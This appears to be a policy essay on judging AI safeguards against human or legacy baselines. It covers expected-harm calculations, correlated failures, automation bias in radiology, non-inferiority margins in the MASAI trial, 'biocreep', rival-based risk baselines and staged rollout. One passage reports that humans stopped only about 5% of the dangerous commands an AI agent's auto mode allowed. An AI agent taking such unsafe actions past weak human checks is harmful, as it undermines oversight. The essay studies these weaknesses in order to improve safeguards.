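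Suppose the incumbent makes 1,000 errors a month, each with a harm of 1. An AI makes only 600 of these errors, but has a 5% chance each month of a shared failure with a harm of 10,000. The AI's expected monthly harm is 600 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 1,100. Leaving aside running costs, it is slightly worse than the incumbent, although it makes 40% fewer everyday errors. The two would be equal if the monthly chance of a shared failure were 4%.

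A short trial would probably give the wrong answer. An AI with a 5% monthly risk has a 54% chance of going a year without a shared failure, and it would then look 40% better than the incumbent. Ruling out a monthly risk of 4% or more with 95% confidence requires 74 months without a shared failure, or just over six years, because 74 is the smallest whole number $n$ for which $0.96^n \le 0.05$. Even an AI with a true monthly risk of 1% would have less than a 50% chance of going that long without one.

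A vendor can't speed this up by counting 74 customers for one month each. If every customer receives the same update at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage, the 74 customers amount to a single trial.

Reducing the harm is easier than measuring the risk. If the vendor cut the harm of a shared failure to 1,000 by releasing updates in stages, the AI's expected harm would fall to 650. The AI would then be better than the incumbent unless the monthly risk was above 40%, and six months without a failure would be enough to rule out a risk that high.

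The harm figures are judgements that people will disagree about, but the calculation shows which disagreements affect the decision. Someone who puts the harm of a shared failure at 7,000 should prefer the AI, whose expected harm would then be 950, while someone who puts it at 20,000 should firmly reject the AI.

### The three options side by side

Running costs can change the result. Suppose the existing safeguard is a team of reviewers who miss 1,000 of 5,000 harmful items a month, and that misses are the only errors. Paying the reviewers costs as much as 500 misses, and running the AI costs as much as 100. Shorter shifts would reduce the reviewers' misses to 700 but add the equivalent of 100 misses to the wage bill.

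| | Everyday misses | Expected harm from shared failures | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers as they are | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Reviewers on shorter shifts | 700 | 0 | 600 | 1,300 |
| AI alone | 600 | 500 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Both, if reviewers catch 80% of what the AI lets through | 120 | 100 | 600 | 820 |
| Both, if reviewers catch 30% of what the AI lets through | 420 | 350 | 600 | 1,370 |

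The AI now beats the reviewers because it is much cheaper. Using both can be by far the best option, since the reviewers also limit the damage from a shared failure, but it is better than the AI alone only if the reviewers catch more than about 45% of what the AI lets through. If both methods also raised false alarms, using them together would combine most of those alarms, and the reviewers would have to catch even more to justify their cost.

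### When a second check adds little

Reviewers who catch 80% of harmful items overall may catch far fewer of those the AI misses. In the experiment with permission prompts, people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, far below the 45% needed in the example.

A second AI may not be much more use. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated.

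Some of this overlap could exist because certain questions are hard for all models, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan argued about earlier results. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by smaller models' failures, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

Leading models overlapped much less with weaker ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a weak model can still be a poor addition to a vote because it makes more mistakes. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote of 11 models of mixed ability.

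Overlap can also distort the comparison behind a decision. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. A panel of graders doesn't necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues also built a panel of ten judges from five smaller models, each prompted in two ways. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better when they counted all ten votes as separate evidence, but not when they counted each item once.

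People can also become less careful because the AI is there. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, they typically caught 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the AI's prompts. In the example above, that drop would turn a useful second check into a waste of money. The study was small, and its scans included unusually many AI errors.

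Wrong advice can be even more damaging than a missing warning. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but not how much harm this does in practice.

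Average performance can improve even when an AI makes people much worse at some cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed intensive-care cases. The AI's predictions made them 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If three-quarters of cases were of the first kind and a quarter of the second, average performance would still improve.

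People working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently couldn't tell when to trust it. But a good score on written cases doesn't show that the model could safely treat patients.

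In other settings, adding AI has worked well. In a trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths during colonoscopies helped doctors find growths in 55% of patients, compared with 40% without it. Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A doctor can look at the spot that the software has marked, but checking a whole diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. If Sánchez is right, a moderation tool should highlight the suspicious phrase instead of giving a verdict. Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's output, which would keep their judgement independent but save them no time.

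### Breast screening and the non-inferiority margin

An organisation may reasonably accept a slightly worse safeguard if it saves enough money or staff time. Before the trial, the organisation sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance it will accept. The new method passes only if the results make a drop larger than the margin unlikely. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial may not detect even a large difference.

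For example, European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. It therefore replaced the second reader for low-risk scans and assisted the radiologists on every scan.

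The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

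| | Double reading | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The margin was 20%, so AI support could pass only if the trial ruled out a rate of interval cancers more than 1.20 times the rate with double reading. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 10%. In a programme that screens a million women, the result is consistent with between about 620 fewer interval cancers and about 320 more. ecancer's statement that AI support reduces these cancers by 12% is too strong, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

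A 20% margin is also looser than it sounds. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous scan. On that basis, only about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group were avoidable misses. The margin allowed for about 19 more, which would have increased the avoidable misses by two-thirds or doubled them.

The strongest result for the AI is that it found 76 more cancers at screening with no more false alarms. Yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared later, and others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

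AI support also cut the number of scan readings by 44.2%, according to Sánchez. That saving was the only reason to accept a margin, which meant risking extra cancers. The trial doesn't show that a programme could do without radiologists, because at least one read every scan. It also tested a single AI system with fairly experienced radiologists in one country. It recruited for only 20 months, and an AI with a 4% monthly risk of a shared failure would still have a 44% chance of avoiding one in that time.

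*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes how drug regulators set margins. They work out the largest loss that would still preserve part of the old treatment's known benefit, typically at least half, and the largest loss doctors would consider acceptable. They then use the smaller of the two. For a moderation system that stops 6,000 harmful posts, preserving half the benefit would let a replacement stop as few as 3,000. If the platform would accept at most 300 extra misses, the margin should be 300. Sponsors may prefer wide margins because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases a trial needs.

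A carelessly run trial also makes it easier for a worse safeguard to pass. If some reviewers assigned to work without the AI consult it anyway, the two groups become more alike and a real loss is harder to detect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of participants use the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

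### How small losses add up

A margin that is reasonable once can be dangerous if an organisation uses it repeatedly. Suppose each new version of a filter catches 10% fewer harmful posts than the one before, and the organisation accepts it because it is cheaper and the loss is within the margin. After five replacements, the filter catches $0.9^5$, or 59%, as many harmful posts as the original. If the original caught 80% of them, the latest version catches 47%.

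Medical researchers call this "biocreep". *A victim of its own progress* warns about it in migraine drugs, where a trial may test a third drug against a second that was tested only against the first. The decline becomes likely when people choose by cost or convenience, but it isn't inevitable, because some new drugs are better than the old ones. AI vendors replace their products much faster than drug companies do, so five replacements might take only a couple of years.

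The paper's remedy is to base margins partly on the original evidence that the first drug worked. An organisation could likewise compare every new filter with the original safeguard as well as the latest one. It can keep an old model and run it on today's posts, which is better than relying on the model's old scores because users and attackers change their habits. It can't do this with human reviewers, so it has to keep a few of them working or set an absolute limit, such as a maximum miss rate, while their performance is still known.

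### Repairing the incumbent

A badly run safeguard makes any AI look good by comparison, so the right response may be to fix the existing safeguard. The expected-harm rule allows for this if the repair is included as an option. In the table, shorter shifts reduced the reviewers' total from 1,500 to 1,300, which removed two-thirds of the AI's advantage. If shorter shifts had reduced misses to 500 instead of 700, the reviewers would have beaten the AI.

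Repairing the existing safeguard should count as an alternative only if somebody will pay for the repair and carry it out. Amsterdam, for example, gave up its algorithm and has since repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias in the old process. Comparing an AI with human reviewers who will be better one day is a version of the "people could be different" fallacy.

Waiting also has a cost. On the figures in the table, keeping the reviewers as they are costs 300 a month more than switching to the AI, so a six-month delay would cost 1,800. That may be worth paying, but only if the organisation uses the time to find out whether the risk is really 5%.

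### People who lose from a better average

A new safeguard may make fewer mistakes than the old one, but that doesn't help the people it wrongly accuses of fraud. Suppose the old safeguard wrongly accuses 100 people a month and the AI wrongly accuses 60, including 50 whom the old one would have left alone. Those 50 can fairly say that the switch harmed them.

But the incumbent wrongs 90 people whom the AI would have left alone, and their complaint is just as good. Keeping the incumbent isn't a neutral choice, so the objection doesn't rule out switching. It does mean the organisation owes each of the 60 a quick way to clear their name and should check who they are.

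Adding up harms can still mislead if every error counts the same. Ten false accusations against one person probably do more harm than one against each of ten people, and automated systems can concentrate errors on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. An organisation can allow for this by giving more weight to repeated errors against the same person, or by refusing any switch that leaves a particular group worse off.

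The second approach sets a fixed limit that no gain for everybody else can override. The drawback is that if a new filter would prevent wrongful removals for 10,000 people but cause them for 50 more people in one small group, a strict limit would still require keeping the old filter. It would usually be better to find out why the new filter fails that group and keep the old process for them until the vendor has fixed it.

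### When rivals are the baseline

The choice of baseline can also give companies an excuse to lower their standards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of leading AI companies. These companies often consider marginal risk, which is how much a model increases risk compared with some baseline. As of October 2025, at least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to rivals' models as a possible baseline. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its own safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

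The argument for this is that safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. The argument does not apply to accidents. If a company with 100 million users removes a filter that stops dangerous health advice, those users lose its protection whatever other companies do.

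The brief describes two ways standards could decline. In a race to the bottom, one careless company leads all the others to cut their safeguards. In the second, which the brief compares to slowly boiling a frog, each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small, and nobody tracks the total. The second process is the same as biocreep, but across an industry.

OpenAI's policy at the time partly protected against this by allowing a reduction only if the company announced it, judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. If every company followed such a rule perfectly, standards could not fall below those of the least careful developer. But companies can't easily see how well a rival's safeguards work. If each company aims for safeguards 5% more protective than its rival's but underestimates those safeguards by 10%, its own end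 up about 5% weaker than the rival's, and standards fall with every round.

A company deciding whether to remove a filter should compare the result with what its own users have now. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more people. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one.

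### A legal baseline for self-driving cars

A law can set a more demanding baseline than current practice. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers can't authorise any vehicles under the Act until Parliament has approved these principles.

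The Department for Transport explains the standard in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles. Average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or careless, so matching them would be a weak test. The careful and competent driver resembles a safeguard that works as the handbook describes. The second aim compares automated vehicles with what would actually happen on the roads.

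A vehicle could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and careful and competent ones cause 60. A vehicle that causes 80 fails the first test, but keeping it off the road would lead to up to 20 more crashes for every such distance it would have driven. A vehicle that causes 60 passes the first test, but if cheap robotaxis doubled the traffic, total crashes would rise to 120 and it would fail the second.

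The government proposes requiring self-driving vehicles only to be "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. It argues that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already make the roads safer, and that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. But research it cites suggests that people would be much more willing to accept vehicles that were safer than careful drivers.

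The draft contains no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. Officials would instead assess how a vehicle behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic laws, and then report every year on how the whole fleet performs. The annual reports are essential because a vehicle could behave well in tests and still crash too often.

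*Automated vehicles* also says that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle is weaker because it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. It might therefore allow a small rise in injuries to cyclists.

A regulator could write a similar rule for content moderation, requiring platforms to compare their AI with a trained, rested reviewer who has enough time for each post. A platform could then no longer make its AI look better by cutting its review teams.

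### Launching a safeguard and switching it off

Even a good comparison can be wrong about live use, so an organisation should launch a new safeguard in a way that would reveal the error. It should start with shadow running, where the existing safeguard still makes the decisions, because this allows the paired comparison that Amsterdam lost. But shadow running can't show how attackers will respond to the AI, or how reviewers will behave once they rely on it. AI Frontiers recommends testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

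The next step is to release the AI to a small share of users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to last long enough for faults to show. A crash appears within minutes, but a wrongly refused benefit may go unnoticed for months, so a day at 1% of users would be long enough to test some safeguards but not others.

The organisation should also keep sending a random 5% of cases through the old process as a comparison group. In the earlier example, this would mean about 20 extra misses a month, plus the reviewers' wages. After two months the old process would have handled about 500 harmful items, which is probably enough to distinguish its 20% miss rate from the AI's 12% if somebody carefully rechecks cases from both groups. Staff won't notice such differences in routine work. Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening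 reaction to infection. An independent test eventually found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were wrong. Doctors couldn't have noticed this themselves because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

Appeals need to be available from the first day. They can reduce the total harm from false alarms even if the AI makes just as many. If a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm when it lasts a month and 0.1 when a person reverses it within a day, reversing 80% of wrongful blocks that quickly cuts their total harm by 72%. Successful appeals also help show which groups the AI treats badly, although people who don't know they can appeal will be missing from the figures.

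The organisation should write down in advance what would make it switch back and who can order the switch. Suppose staff recheck a random 5% of the AI's cases and normally find about 30 misses a month. Chance alone would trigger a rule to switch back at 50 less than once in 1,000 months. If the AI became as bad as the old reviewers, the rule would probably take effect within two months. A shared failure needs a much faster response, such as an automatic stop when the share of items the AI flags suddenly doubles or falls to zero.

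Switching back works only if the old process still exists and is still effective. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, experienced doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. Sánchez cautions that different patients or other changes could explain the fall. But if the doctors had lost some skill, a clinic that switched the AI off would have missed more growths than it did before introducing it. Rotating all the reviewers through the 5% comparison group would keep them in practice.
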